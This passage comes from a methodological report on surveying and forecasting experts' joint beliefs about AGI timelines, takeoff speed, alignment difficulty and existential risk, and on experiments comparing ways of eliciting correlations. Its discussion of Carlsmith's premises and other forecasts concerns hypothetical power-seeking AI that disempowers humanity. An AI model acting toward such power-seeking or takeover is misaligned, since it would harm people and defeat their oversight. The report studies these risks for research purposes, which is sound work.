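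Field's most useful finding for joint beliefs may be that respondents who knew the term "instrumental convergence" better were less likely to think that others overstate catastrophic risk (correlation −0.23). The term refers to the tendency of systems with very different goals to seek the same means, such as staying switched on, and only 21% of respondents knew it fairly well or better. The correlation may reflect what respondents had read. Someone who reads the AI safety literature will meet arguments for short timelines, fast takeoff and hard alignment in the same places, and may accept all of them for unrelated reasons. A survey would then find these opinions correlated across people, even if every reader considered the three quantities independent.

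### The Summit on Existential Security

The Summit's organisers asked respondents for the year by which they thought AGI had a 50% chance of arriving, and for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. They defined AGI as AI that can fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, whether or not anyone adopts it. Fifty-nine respondents agreed to let the organisers share their answers.

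The median date for AGI was 2033, and the middle half of the answers ran from 2031 to 2036. Nearly three quarters of respondents gave AGI at least a 50% chance by 2035. Some said they would have given dates one to three years earlier if the definition had covered only computer-based work. The median risk was 25% and the mean 34%, with answers from 5% to 95%. Nine people gave 70% or more.

The correlation between AGI date and risk was −0.25, so people who gave earlier dates tended to give higher risks. With 59 people, the approximate 95% interval is −0.48 to 0.01, which just includes zero. Even if −0.25 is accurate, the link is weak. An AGI date one standard deviation later goes with a risk estimate about 6 percentage points lower, while the standard deviation of the risk estimates is 24 points.

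Respondents also said where they wanted more resources to go, and their strongest preference was for work on people using AI to seize power, which 43 of the 59 wanted to expand. On takeover by misaligned AI, those who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards more resources, and those who expected it later leaned towards fewer. The first group may consider alignment harder, but they may also just think the problem is more urgent or that others neglect it.

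The risk question doesn't measure beliefs about alignment difficulty either. It covers every cause of extinction or disempowerment, and one respondent attributed most of their estimate to effects such as nuclear war following technological change. Respondents also disagreed about whether a future run by AIs that kept human values would count as disempowerment. Like any forecast of catastrophe, the answer depends on the time available as well as on difficulty. Attendees did disagree about alignment itself in the papers they circulated before the event, but the questionnaire had no question about it. Some thought developers had largely dealt with the worrying signs in recent models, while others considered current models meaningfully misaligned.

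Critics objected to the sample. One argued that the organisers had invited people who already shared a set of ideas, given them papers promoting some of those ideas, and then polled them. This critic guessed that the invitees represented about 30% of thinking on AI safety and existential risk. Another complained that the event mixed a few leading thinkers with many other people, and named several schools of thought that a fair sample should cover, including MIRI's and the campaign to pause AI. An attendee estimated that about half of those schools were decently represented.

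One of the organisers accepted that an event about existential risk selects for people concerned about it, but doubted that the reading had much influence, because attendees' votes had soon decided which papers were prominent and many people had probably completed the survey before reading them. That is a reasonable response to the charge of coaching, but it doesn't justify applying the −0.25 to AI experts in general.

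### How selection changes a correlation

Selection affects averages in a fairly obvious way. Grace and colleagues cite the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of human extinction from AI by 2100. The Summit's 25% covers more outcomes and more causes, but much of the difference probably comes from who attended. The effect on correlations is harder to guess, since selection can raise or lower them.

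A narrow range of opinion usually weakens a correlation. Suppose AGI date and risk are linearly related, with a correlation of −0.5 among all experts. If people attend an event purely because of the AGI dates they expect, and those dates vary half as much among attendees as among all experts, the correlation among attendees will be only about −0.28.

Selection can also create a correlation between unrelated opinions. Suppose half of all experts have short timelines and half see a high risk, with no relation between the two. An event then attracts everyone except those who both have long timelines and see a low risk, since they have little reason to come. Half of the attendees with short timelines see a high risk, but all of those with long timelines do, so longer timelines go with higher risk among attendees. The Summit's organisers found the reverse, so this kind of selection can't explain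 their result and may have made the correlation look weaker than it is. However, inviting people from two opposed schools of thought could exaggerate a correlation.

The Expert Survey is much less exposed to these problems. AI Impacts described the topic only as the future of AI progress and paid respondents $50, and 95% of those who started the survey finished it. Only 10% reported a particular interest in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Those who had given the subject little thought gave a median probability of 5% for extinction or severe disempowerment, the same as the whole sample. AI Impacts reasonably concludes that worried researchers didn't produce that median by volunteering in large numbers. But its checks concern individual questions, and the correlation between answers can be wrong even when the median for each question is right.

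The survey also shows how differences between groups can link two answers. Respondents who had studied as undergraduates in Asia expected HLMI to arrive 11 years earlier than the others did. Their median probability of extinction or severe disempowerment was 10%, compared with 5% for those who had studied in Europe or North America. Combining these groups tends to associate early dates with high risk, as at the Summit. The association could come entirely from differences in education or in what people read, without anyone believing that an earlier arrival makes AI more dangerous.

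### Why a correlation across people is not a joint belief

The law of total covariance separates what people believe from how they differ. Covariance is Pearson's correlation multiplied by both standard deviations. Pick a respondent R at random, then draw an arrival date D and a takeoff duration T from that person's joint distribution. Over many such draws,

Cov(D, T) = E[Cov(D, T | R)] + Cov(E[D | R], E[T | R]),

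where E stands for an average. The first term on the right is the average covariance inside people's own beliefs. The second is the covariance between their average dates and their average takeoff durations. A survey that collects one date and one duration from each person contains information about the second term only.

Three hypothetical experts each give a 50% chance to their median date and 25% each to the dates five years earlier and five years later. For takeoff duration, they each give 50% to their median and 25% each to durations one year shorter and one year longer. All three consider date and duration independent.

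| | Median arrival date | Median takeoff duration | Correlation in the expert's own beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 2032 | 2 years | 0 |
| Expert B | 2037 | 4 years | 0 |
| Expert C | 2042 | 6 years | 0 |

The three experts' medians fall on a straight line, so a survey analyst would report a correlation of 1 between timelines and takeoff. But if A learned that AGI would arrive in 2037, A would still expect a two-year takeoff. In the formula, the first term is 0 and the second is 6.7. Averaging the three joint distributions gives a correlation of 0.69, which comes entirely from disagreement between the experts.

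The experts could believe the opposite of what the survey seems to show. Suppose each is certain that a later arrival would mean a shorter takeoff, with a correlation of −1. Their medians don't change, so the survey analyst still reports a correlation of 1. The first term is now −2.5, but the averaged distribution still has a correlation of 0.43. If every expert instead gave the same two medians, the survey could show no correlation, however strongly they all believed that early AI would bring a fast takeoff.

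The second term still matters to an outsider. Someone who trusts A, B and C equally should treat an arrival in 2027 as evidence for A, the only one who thought it possible, and should then expect a takeoff of about two years. The 0.69 is a sensible joint belief for this outsider, although none of the experts holds it. How far to trust it depends on why the experts' opinions line up. The way their medians line up is informative if A understands AI progress better than C, but the outsider learns very little from it if A and C merely repeat what their colleagues think, which is one form of the bundling of beliefs that psychologists have studied.

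The Summit's −0.25 also belongs to the second term. An attendee who gave a date of 2030 and a risk of 40% might still put the risk at 40% if AGI arrived in 2045, or might put it at 10%. To find out, the organisers would have had to ask attendees for the risk under two different AGI arrival dates.

### What the public data could show

Grace and colleagues report the Expert Survey's date, takeoff and alignment results separately, but they have also published anonymised answers, so anyone can pair one person's responses to different questions. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) reanalysed the individual date forecasts and released the code and source data. In that reanalysis, the middle half of the experts gave anything from a 1% to a 60% chance that machines will be able to do all tasks or occupations by 2048.

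Adamczewski also found that the way AI Impacts asked for dates had large effects on the answers. According to Grace and colleagues, people who gave probabilities for fixed years put the 50% point for HLMI 34 years away, twice as far as people who gave years for fixed probabilities. Mixing the two groups in a new analysis would add variation unrelated to takeoff and obscure any correlation. Ranking each person only against others who saw the same format would solve this.

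Comparing the two formats could also expose a false correlation. Some people give high probabilities to almost anything. In the fixed-years format, they would appear to expect both early HLMI and a fast takeoff, because both answers are probabilities. In the fixed-probabilities format, respondents give the date as a number of years, so the habit has less effect. A correlation that appeared only in the fixed-years group would probably reflect how people use percentages. But with about 87 people in each group for the superintelligence question, a correlation within 0.21 of zero could be due to chance.

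Careless or unstable answers also make correlations look weaker than they are. If half the variation in each answer is noise, a true correlation of 0.4 between people's opinions will appear as 0.2. A result near zero would therefore be weak evidence that the opinions are unrelated. A clear correlation between early dates and fast takeoff, however, would at least show that researchers' opinions are related in the way Forethought's argument suggests.

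Other data could extend this to risk. The Summit's organisers hold 59 paired answers on dates and risks. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes another survey whose respondents gave both a date for HLMI and a chance of extremely bad outcomes. These respondents had much in common with the Summit's attendees. Half expected HLMI by 2030, and three quarters gave more than a 10% chance of such outcomes. Repeated surveys of the same people, such as the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, could show whether people who change one forecast also change another. That would come closer to measuring a joint belief, although one piece of news can change two forecasts for separate reasons.

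None of these analyses can recover the first term of the formula, because it depends on answers to questions that nobody asked. AI Impacts could estimate it without making its survey longer. It could ask one random group to suppose they had learned that HLMI will arrive in 2030, ask another group to suppose the same for 2050, and ask both for the chance of superintelligence within two years of HLMI. Random allocation makes the groups comparable, so the difference between their average answers estimates how much the date changes respondents' answers on average. With 280 people in each group and a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, the estimate would be accurate to within about 4 points. If half the respondents thought early AI made a fast takeoff more likely and half thought the reverse, the two averages might be identical, and the survey would have to ask each person about both dates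 to reveal the disagreement.

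## Conditional forecasts about AI

Asking one person to forecast an outcome for both an early and a late AGI arrival date produces two conditional forecasts. Together with that person's forecast of the date itself, they give a joint distribution without a copula. AI forecasters have published quite a few conditional forecasts since 2021, but most give the probability of a catastrophe conditional on the date of AGI, without separate estimates for takeoff speed and alignment difficulty.

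### From a date forecast to a joint distribution

In *Forecasting thread*, Eli Lifland (2022) asked forum users how likely an AI-caused existential catastrophe would be if AGI arrived in each of five periods. Lifland also gave a probability that AGI would arrive in each period, which completes the joint distribution over arrival time and catastrophe.

| AGI arrives | Probability | Chance of catastrophe, supposing that date | Probability of both |
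|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | 1% | 65% | 0.7% |
| 2025 to 2030 | 8% | 60% | 4.8% |
| 2030 to 2040 | 28% | 55% | 15.4% |
| 2040 to 2060 | 25% | 50% | 12.5% |
| After 2060 | 38% | 45% | 17.1% |
| Any time | 100% | | 50.5% |

The link between when AGI arrives and whether a catastrophe follows is weak. Someone with these beliefs who learned that a catastrophe had happened would raise their probability that AGI came before 2030 only from 9% to 11%. The timeline estimates are badly outdated, but an analyst can replace them and keep the conditional probabilities. If 2025–2030 were given half the probability and the later periods shared the rest in their old proportions, the total risk would rise only to about 55%. This assumes that the evidence for changing the timelines doesn't also change the conditional probabilities.

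Lifland also divided the 50% chance of avoiding catastrophe into three groups of futures. Ten percentage points came from futures where alignment turns out not to be very hard, 20 from hard technical work without much help from governance, and 20 from hard technical work plus a coordinated slowdown. Lifland guessed that AI timelines matter little in the first group and most in the second. If so, how strongly timelines are linked to catastrophe depends on how hard alignment is.

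Counting duplicate accounts once, 37 people estimated the risk both if AGI arrives in 2025–2030 and if it arrives after 2060. The median estimate was 70% for the earlier period and 34% for the later one. Thirty-five people gave the later period a lower risk, and two gave it a higher risk. This is evidence that individuals' risk estimates depend on when they assume AGI will arrive, which the Summit's correlation of −0.25 could not provide. However, the participants chose to take part and could see each other's answers.

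The poll then became a question on Metaculus, a public forecasting platform. In November 2025, the forecast on Metaculus' *How does the level of existential risk posed by AGI* (2022) was a 50% risk if AGI arrives in 2025–2029, 28% if it arrives in the 2030s, 16% in 2040–2059 and 15% in the rest of the century. The risk falls much more steeply with later arrival than in Lifland's forecast. However, a combined forecast may not match any one person's beliefs. Metaculus also has a separate question on takeoff, which asks for the number of months from a weak AGI to superintelligence and had a single forecast of 28.7 months for all arrival dates.

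### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known set of conditional forecasts in the field comes from *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021), which breaks the case for catastrophe by 2070 into a chain of six premises and gives each a probability conditional on all the earlier ones being true. The premises concern what Carlsmith calls APS systems, which make and carry out plans, understand how power would help them, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power.

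| Premise | Probability, supposing the earlier ones | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Aligned ones are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
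| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Premise 1 covers timelines and premise 3 covers alignment difficulty, so the chain gives a 20.8% joint probability that APS systems are possible by 2070, that people have strong reasons to build them, and that alignment is hard in Carlsmith's sense. It can't give the overall probability that alignment is hard, because Carlsmith estimates premise 3 only for the case where the first two premises are true. It also doesn't show whether alignment would be harder in 2030 than in 2065.

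In explaining the 40% probability for premise 3, Carlsmith remarks that 50 years is a long time to make progress on controlling what AI systems aim for. Raising premise 1 from 65% to 95% lifts the total to 7.5% if nothing else changes. But if the extra probability comes from much earlier dates, most of those 50 years disappear, and premise 3 should go up too.

Premise 3 is also an imperfect measure of alignment difficulty. It compares how hard it is to build aligned systems with how hard it is to build misaligned ones that someone would still want to deploy, so strict liability laws or better testing could make it false without making alignment any easier.

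Carlsmith doesn't give takeoff speed its own premise but discusses it under premise 5, where a rapid escalation of capabilities leaves less time to learn from failures and gives whoever is a few months ahead a larger advantage. His 40% for that premise is an average over fast and slow takeoffs, and the published numbers don't show how much it depends on speed. To use invented figures, it could come from a 30% chance of a fast takeoff with a 75% chance of disempowerment and a 70% chance of a slow one with a 25% chance. It could also come from a belief that speed hardly matters.

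Carlsmith treats the numbers as uncertain. Low and high estimates for the premises give totals from about 1% to about 40%, and Carlsmith's central estimate varies between 1% and 10% depending on mood. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the total to over 10%. Open Philanthropy, which had published the report, commissioned reviews of it. The reviewers' own totals ranged from far below 1% to more than 75%, so agreeing on how to divide up the question evidently did little to bring the estimates closer together.

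### Whether long chains make the answer too small

One objection to arguments of this form is what Yudkowsky calls the "multiple stage fallacy". People rarely give any premise a probability above about 90%, and ten premises at 90% multiply to 35%, so an author could make almost any claim look unlikely by splitting it into enough premises.

A second problem, which bears more directly on joint beliefs, is that people may not thoroughly imagine the world they are asked to condition on. For premise 5, that is a world where the first four premises have come true. Suppose someone gives each of three premises 60% when considering it alone, but would give the second 85% if the first were true, and the third 95% if both were true. The probability that all three are true is then 48%. If they forget to update and multiply the three original figures, they get 22%.

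Carlsmith accepts both worries and adds a third, that the conclusion can be true even if a premise is false. For example, an AI that doesn't qualify as an APS system might still seize power. Carlsmith therefore treats the 5% as a lower bound and would add a percentage point or two.

The reply is that short arguments can also mislead, because a forecaster who guesses the conclusion directly may overlook how many things it requires. Carlsmith also tried a version with three premises: 65% for APS systems, 35% for hard alignment and 20% for catastrophe, which again multiply to about 5%. Versions that ask for the chance of things going well give the same overall estimate. This is a weak test, because Carlsmith was already used to the original numbers and deliberately kept the versions consistent. Randomly assigning people to the long or short version would be much more informative.

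The shorter version provides one number missing from the longer one. Hard alignment has a 40% chance if incentives to build APS systems are strong, and a 35% chance overall. Since strong incentives have an 80% chance, these figures imply a 15% chance of hard alignment if incentives are weak. This is consistent with Carlsmith's explanation that fewer misaligned systems would look worth deploying without strong incentives.

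### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament from June to October 2022 with 80 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate short-range forecasts) and 89 experts. The tournament had no conditional questions about extinction from AI, but the institute asked such questions in a later survey. Hadshar, writing with the institute, reports the same people's forecasts of AGI. The fourth row of the table is calculated from the first three.

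| Median forecast | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AGI by 2070 | 13% | 20% |
| Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.225% | 2% |
| Extinction by 2100, supposing AGI by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction by 2100, supposing no AGI by 2070 | 0.1% | 1% |
| Extinction by 2200, supposing AGI by 2070 | 3% | 7% |

For the superforecasters, AGI by 2070 contributes 13% × 1% = 0.13 percentage points of the total risk, which leaves about 0.1 points for the 87% of futures without it. This split is rough because medians across forecasters don't have to combine the way one person's probabilities do, and because the second row covers only extinction caused by AI, while the conditional questions covered extinction from any cause. The link between AGI by 2070 and extinction is also partly automatic, since AGI that arrives later has less than 30 years to cause extinction before the 2100 deadline.

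In the last row, moving the deadline to 2200 triples the superforecasters' figure but barely changes the experts'. The superforecasters apparently think that if AGI leads to extinction, it will probably take a long time.

The survey also included a condition closer to takeoff, that the world economy grows by more than 15% in a single year by 2070. Superforecasters put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 1% under this condition, the same as their forecast conditional on AGI. The experts gave 3%, half their forecast conditional on AGI. Perhaps they took explosive growth as a sign that AI was still working for people. But there were only 23 experts, and nobody was paid for accuracy, so the difference may mean very little.

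### Conditional trees

Nobody can check a forecast of human extinction by 2100 in time to learn from it. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) therefore looked for earlier events that would change people's minds. They asked 21 experts and three superforecasters for the probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100, and then for events, at least 10% likely, that would change that probability substantially. They turned the replies into 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and what probability they would give to extinction if it happened and if it didn't. These estimates form a simplified Bayesian network.

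McCaslin and colleagues ranked the questions by value of information, which is how much a forecaster expects the answer to change their forecast. For example, a forecaster might put the probability of extinction at 5%. If an event has a 1% chance of happening and would raise that forecast to 50%, learning whether it happens changes the forecast by 0.9 percentage points on average. If another event has a 40% chance of happening and would raise the forecast only to 8%, the average change is 2.4 points, so the question about the less dramatic event is more valuable.

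On this measure, the new questions that resolve by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. The most informative question overall was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths by 2050 and the response would be ineffective. It achieved only 6.3% of the maximum value, and most others achieved less than 2%. In a related project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk and had them search for questions that would settle their disagreement by 2030. One of the best questions would close only about 5% of the gap between the two sides.

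Experts in the conditional trees study put more weight on alignment than superforecasters did, and one of their most informative questions was whether there would still be no aligned AGI in 2070. The answer would be yes if somebody had built an AGI and failed to align it, but also if nobody had built an AGI at all. Anyone using the answers to form a joint belief about timelines and alignment would have to separate these two cases.

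Metaculus has put ten of the study's questions to the public on its *Conditional Trees* (2024) page. More forecasters would help, since quick judgements by eight people about improbable events decades away are a very weak basis for a ranking.

### The expert panel's "rapid" scenario

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel that repeatedly surveys the same experts, superforecasters and members of the public. It found that about half of the variation in forecasts comes from disagreement between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty, which single best guesses leave out.

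In the eighth wave of its expert survey, in April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and for the year if so. The median expert gave an 80% chance. Assuming it happens, the median expert gave a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying by 80% gives unconditional chances of 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the unconditional median falls between those years, not in 2050.

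In the same wave, panellists forecast when a "rapid AI progress" scenario would come about. They forecast other outcomes given that scenario in the ninth wave, in May and June. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the scenario has AI matching or surpassing the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, while in the slow scenario AI is only a capable assistant. The median expert gave these chances of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years:

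| Catastrophe by | If progress to 2030 is slow | If progress to 2030 is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Panellists have also made forecasts about cybercrime, democracy and health that depend on the speed of AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that experts expect 500,000 deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 if progress is rapid, and 1.65 million if it is slow.

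A joint distribution also needs the probability of each scenario. In the 2025 paper, Murphy and colleagues put the average expert's figure for rapid progress at 23%. Experts were estimating what percentage of panellists would choose "rapid" as the best description of progress at the end of 2030, so the 23% is partly a forecast of a vote. If the risk in the third scenario, moderate progress, lies between the risks in the other two, total risk by 2100 could be about 4% to 10%, depending on the moderate scenario's probability and risk.

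Despite its name, the rapid scenario is more about timelines than takeoff, because it specifies how capable AI is in 2030. A panellist could imagine AI reaching that level steadily or through a sudden jump in 2029, and the two paths would have very different implications for what happens next. An earlier wave, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, did cover takeoff, with questions about whether AI-driven research could lead to an explosion of capabilities.

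### Why a conditional forecast is not an effect

Metaculus forecasters put the risk at 50% if AGI arrives in the late 2020s and 16% if it arrives in 2040–2059. Learning that AGI arrived in 2028 would also reveal other things, such as how easy AGI was to build and how hard companies were racing, so the forecasts don't imply that delaying AGI by 20 years would cut the risk by 34 percentage points.

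In an extreme case with invented figures, AI companies are equally likely to be reckless or careful. If they are reckless, AGI has an 80% chance of arriving early, and the risk of catastrophe is 40% whenever it arrives. If they are careful, AGI has a 20% chance of arriving early, and the risk is 10% whenever it arrives. The chance of catastrophe given an early AGI is then 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 10% = 34%, and given a late AGI it is 16%. But a chip shortage that delayed AGI without changing the companies would leave the overall risk at 25%. The 18-point gap arises entirely because early AGI is evidence that the companies are reckless.

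The error can also occur in the opposite direction. A forecaster who accepts Altman's overhang argument could think that late AGI would be good news, because it suggests that companies were careful, but that imposing a delay would make things worse.

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) explicitly addresses the causal question, asking which arrival date would minimise total existential risk. That total includes dangers other than AI, which keep accumulating while the world waits. None of the forecasts above was designed to answer this question. The Forecasting Research Institute says its comparison of scenarios partially identifies the "additional risk posed by rapid near-term AI progress". The comparison is only partial because, although panellists made the causal argument that fast progress leaves society less time to adapt, their forecasts also include everything else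 they would infer from seeing such progress.

A forecast can be conditional on learning a fact ("suppose you learn that AGI arrived in 2028") or on an intervention ("suppose a new law delayed AGI until 2045"). The first kind, the ordinary conditional, is the right one for eliciting a joint belief. A lawmaker considering a waiting period needs the second kind as well. Respondents should know which of the two they are answering.

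### Why unlikely conditions get little effort

Nobody can score a conditional forecast unless the condition comes true. Metaculus asked for the risk if AGI arrived before 2025, and the forecast was 50%. AGI didn't arrive by then, so nobody can score that forecast.

Forecasters have less incentive to think hard about a question that is scored only if an unlikely condition comes true. Under the Brier score, a common scoring rule based on squared errors, someone who believes 50% but carelessly writes 30% loses 0.2² = 0.04 points on average. If the condition has only a 2% chance of coming true, the expected loss falls to 0.0008 points, and the forecaster would gain more by spending an hour on almost any other question.

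Prediction markets can also fail to reward accurate conditional forecasts. In *Will AGI create a consensus among experts*, a play-money market with ten traders, the price implies a 35% chance that AGI leads to an agreed plan for keeping further AI development safe. If no AGI appears by 2050, the market closes without a result, and a trader with the right answer will have tied up a stake for decades and earned nothing. In markets about extinction, traders who correctly bet that it would happen couldn't collect either.

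Asking for joint probabilities instead doesn't solve the problem. A forecaster could put a 2% chance on very early AGI and a 1% chance on very early AGI followed by a fast takeoff, which implies a 50% chance of a fast takeoff given very early AGI. If the 1% figure is off by half a percentage point either way, that conditional probability could be anywhere from 25% to 75%.

The tournament's organisers partly solved the problem of scoring questions about the distant future by rewarding people for predicting what other forecasters would say. These predictions can be scored immediately, and the method would work equally well for conditional forecasts. But it rewards knowledge of one's colleagues, and superforecasters did better than experts at it mainly because they were better at predicting other superforecasters.

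### The three pairs

Timelines and takeoff are the only pair that forecasters have addressed almost directly. In METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), eight experts and ten superforecasters assumed that AI had matched top human researchers on various AI research tasks by 2027. They estimated the probability that AI progress would become more than three times as fast, with each year bringing as much improvement as the previous three. Showing whether their takeoff forecasts depend on timelines would require asking the same question with a different date, such as 2037.

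Carlsmith's third premise comes closest to a forecast of alignment difficulty conditional on timelines, but he assigns it a single probability for all arrival dates up to 2070. Lifland and the Metaculus forecasters distinguish between dates, but they forecast catastrophe rather than alignment difficulty.

The third pair, takeoff speed and alignment difficulty, has the strongest argument for a common cause but has received the least attention. A 2020 forum poll asked readers for the chance of catastrophe after a gradual takeoff and after a sudden one, but none of these projects asked how hard alignment would be in each case.

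## Experiments comparing ways of asking about dependence

Someone who believes that alignment is more likely to be hard if takeoff is fast could express this as a correlation, as a probability or as a choice between two bets. In principle the answers should agree, but people find some formats much harder than others. Decision analysts have run a handful of experiments since the 1980s to find out which formats work. They mostly asked students about quantities such as height, weight and share returns, because the answers could be checked against data.

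### Six formats for one belief

*Assessing dependence* (Clemen, Fischer and Winkler, 2000) compared six ways of asking about dependence. In the table, the concordance and percentile questions closely follow Clemen and Reilly, and the others apply the general forms in Werner and colleagues to height and weight. The last column shows how a respondent who gives the 70% median answer used earlier should answer each question. Under the normal copula, that answer corresponds to a Spearman correlation of 0.57.

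| Format | Question | Answer if there is no link | Answer for a correlation of 0.57 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct correlation | What is the rank correlation between height and weight? | 0 | 0.57 |
| Verbal scale | How are height and weight related, from 1 (very strong negative relationship) through 4 (none) to 7 (very strong positive)? | 4 | 6 |
| Conditional percentile | A man is 180 cm tall, which is the 70th percentile. What would you estimate for the percentile at which his weight falls? | 50th | 61st |
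| Concordance | Pick two men, A and B, at random. If A is the lighter, what is the probability that A is also shorter than B? | 50% | 70% |
| Conditional probability | Suppose a man's height is above the median. What is the probability that his weight is above its median too? | 50% | 70% |
| Joint probability | What is the probability that a man's height and weight are both in the lower half of their distributions? | 25% | 35% |

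Each step up the verbal scale adds 1/3 to the correlation, so 5 means 0.33 and 6 means 0.67, and respondents can't express 0.57 exactly. For the percentile question, the analyst divides the answer's distance from 50 by the given percentile's distance from 50. An answer of 60 to the question about the 70th percentile gives 10/20, or 0.5.

A small error in an answer changes the implied correlation more in some formats than in others. If a respondent means 70% but answers 75% to the conditional probability question, the implied correlation rises from 0.57 to 0.69. Answering 40% instead of 35% to the joint probability question raises it to 0.80, as does answering the 66th percentile instead of the 61st to the percentile question. For the percentile question, asking about a man at the 90th percentile of height instead of the 70th halves the resulting error in the correlation, because the analyst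 then divides the answer's distance from the 50th percentile by 40 instead of 20.

Some answers are impossible. If a man's height is at the 70th percentile, the expected percentile for his weight must be between 30 and 70, and an answer of 75 would imply a correlation of 1.25. The joint probability in the table can't exceed 50%. Respondents who don't know these limits can easily give answers outside them, whereas most people who know what a correlation is also know that it must be between −1 and 1.

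### The pilot with 58 students

In November 1997, Clemen and Reilly asked 58 business students at Babson College about three pairs of monthly financial returns, using the direct, concordance and percentile formats. All the students had come across correlation before, but only 14 had any experience in the securities industry. They practised on height and weight, then saw the distribution of each return separately. They didn't see a scatterplot, so they had to rely on what they already knew about how the returns moved together.

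The table shows the average answer for each format, converted to a Spearman correlation, with the average error in parentheses.

| Pair of returns | True correlation | Direct | Concordance | Percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 and Dow Jones | 0.95 | 0.81 (0.19) | 0.78 (0.18) | 0.77 (0.22) |
| Chrysler and a car industry index | 0.74 | 0.62 (0.22) | 0.61 (0.26) | 0.66 (0.20) |
| Chrysler and the drug company Eli Lilly | 0.17 | 0.25 (0.32) | 0.09 (0.31) | 0.21 (0.31) |
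| All three | | (0.24) | (0.25) | (0.24) |

The students' average answers put the three pairs in the right order under every format, so the students understood the questions at least roughly. Their individual answers were much less accurate. Someone who said 0.74 for all three pairs would have had an average error of 0.26, hardly worse than the students, although 0.74 is a lucky guess and saying 0.5 for all three would have given an error of 0.34.

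The students underestimated both strong correlations. For the two stock indices, this is partly because nobody can overestimate a correlation of 0.95 by more than 0.05, so even random errors pull the average down. The correlation of 0.74 left much more room for overestimates, so some of that error probably reflects a real tendency to underestimate.

The weakest correlation produced the largest errors, though answers were close to the truth on average. If answers were normally distributed around 0.17 with an average error of 0.31, about a third would have the wrong sign. This is discouraging for AI forecasts, since the link between early automation and fast takeoff in the AI Futures Model corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.3.

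On a seven-point scale of difficulty, the students rated direct correlation 3.00 and the other two formats nearly 3.8. Clemen and Reilly did not claim that any format was best overall. They recommended using several together, for example by calculating the concordance probability that a stated correlation implies and asking whether it looks right.

### Why direct estimates did better in 2000

Clemen and colleagues then tested all six formats in two experiments, and this time one format, direct correlation, was the most accurate. Participants also found it the easiest, and their answers varied less than with the other formats and were rarely mathematically inconsistent.

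Werner and colleagues report that the participants were MBA students with some basic statistical training, and that the pairs included height and weight as well as various shares and stock indices. Joint probability was the least accurate format, and the answers often converted to impossible correlations. Conditional probability came fourth for accuracy and was among the worst for coherence, because the answers often broke the rules of probability. The concordance question and the verbal scale both did reasonably well and rarely produced incoherent answers, even though the verbal scale's conversion from words to numbers was crude.

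These results mostly don't conflict with the pilot, which left out conditional and joint probability, the two formats that students later rated hardest. The three formats it compared were closer in quality, and with only 58 students the pilot could easily have missed an advantage of 0.02 or 0.03 for one of them. The amount of preparation may also have mattered, since Clemen and colleagues found that training in a format improved performance and that experience with the variables helped somewhat.

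The poor result for joint probability is easy to explain, because the conversion greatly magnifies small errors. The result for conditional probability is harder to explain, because the median version in the table is about as sensitive to errors as the concordance question, which did better. The concordance question may be easier because comparing two men is familiar, whereas the conditional question requires people to keep two medians in mind.

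### A study that tested beliefs instead of facts

In *Evaluation of elicitation methods to quantify Bayes linear models*, Revie, Bedford and Walls (2010) were preparing to elicit beliefs about the reliability of military equipment. They wanted a method that would capture what an expert thinks, whether or not the expert is right. They asked 23 postgraduates at the University of Strathclyde about three pairs of quantities: male and female life expectancy in the same country, the height and weight of male students, and the average distance a type of vehicle travels before failure and the distance for one observed vehicle.

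Each student answered in four formats:

- **Direct correlation.** The student states the correlation.
- **Direct calculation.** The student says how much their estimate of Y would rise if X were higher by a given amount, and then gives the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles for Y supposing they knew X exactly.
- **Adjusted expectation.** The student learns the value of Y and gives a new best estimate of X.
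- **Adjusted uncertainty.** The student learns that Y is exactly what they expected and gives a new range for X.

All the students agreed that each pair had a positive but imperfect relationship. Revie and colleagues therefore called an answer inconsistent if the correlation was negative, zero or exactly 1, because it contradicted the student's stated belief. They called correlations outside the range from −1 to 1 incoherent. With 23 students and three pairs, each format received 69 answers.

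| Format | Acceptable | Inconsistent | Incoherent | Times chosen as favourite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct calculation | 67 | 2 | 0 | 27 |
| Direct correlation | 57 | 12 | 0 | 18 |
| Adjusted expectation | 58 | 11 | 0 | 17 |
| Adjusted uncertainty | 41 | 25 | 3 | 7 |

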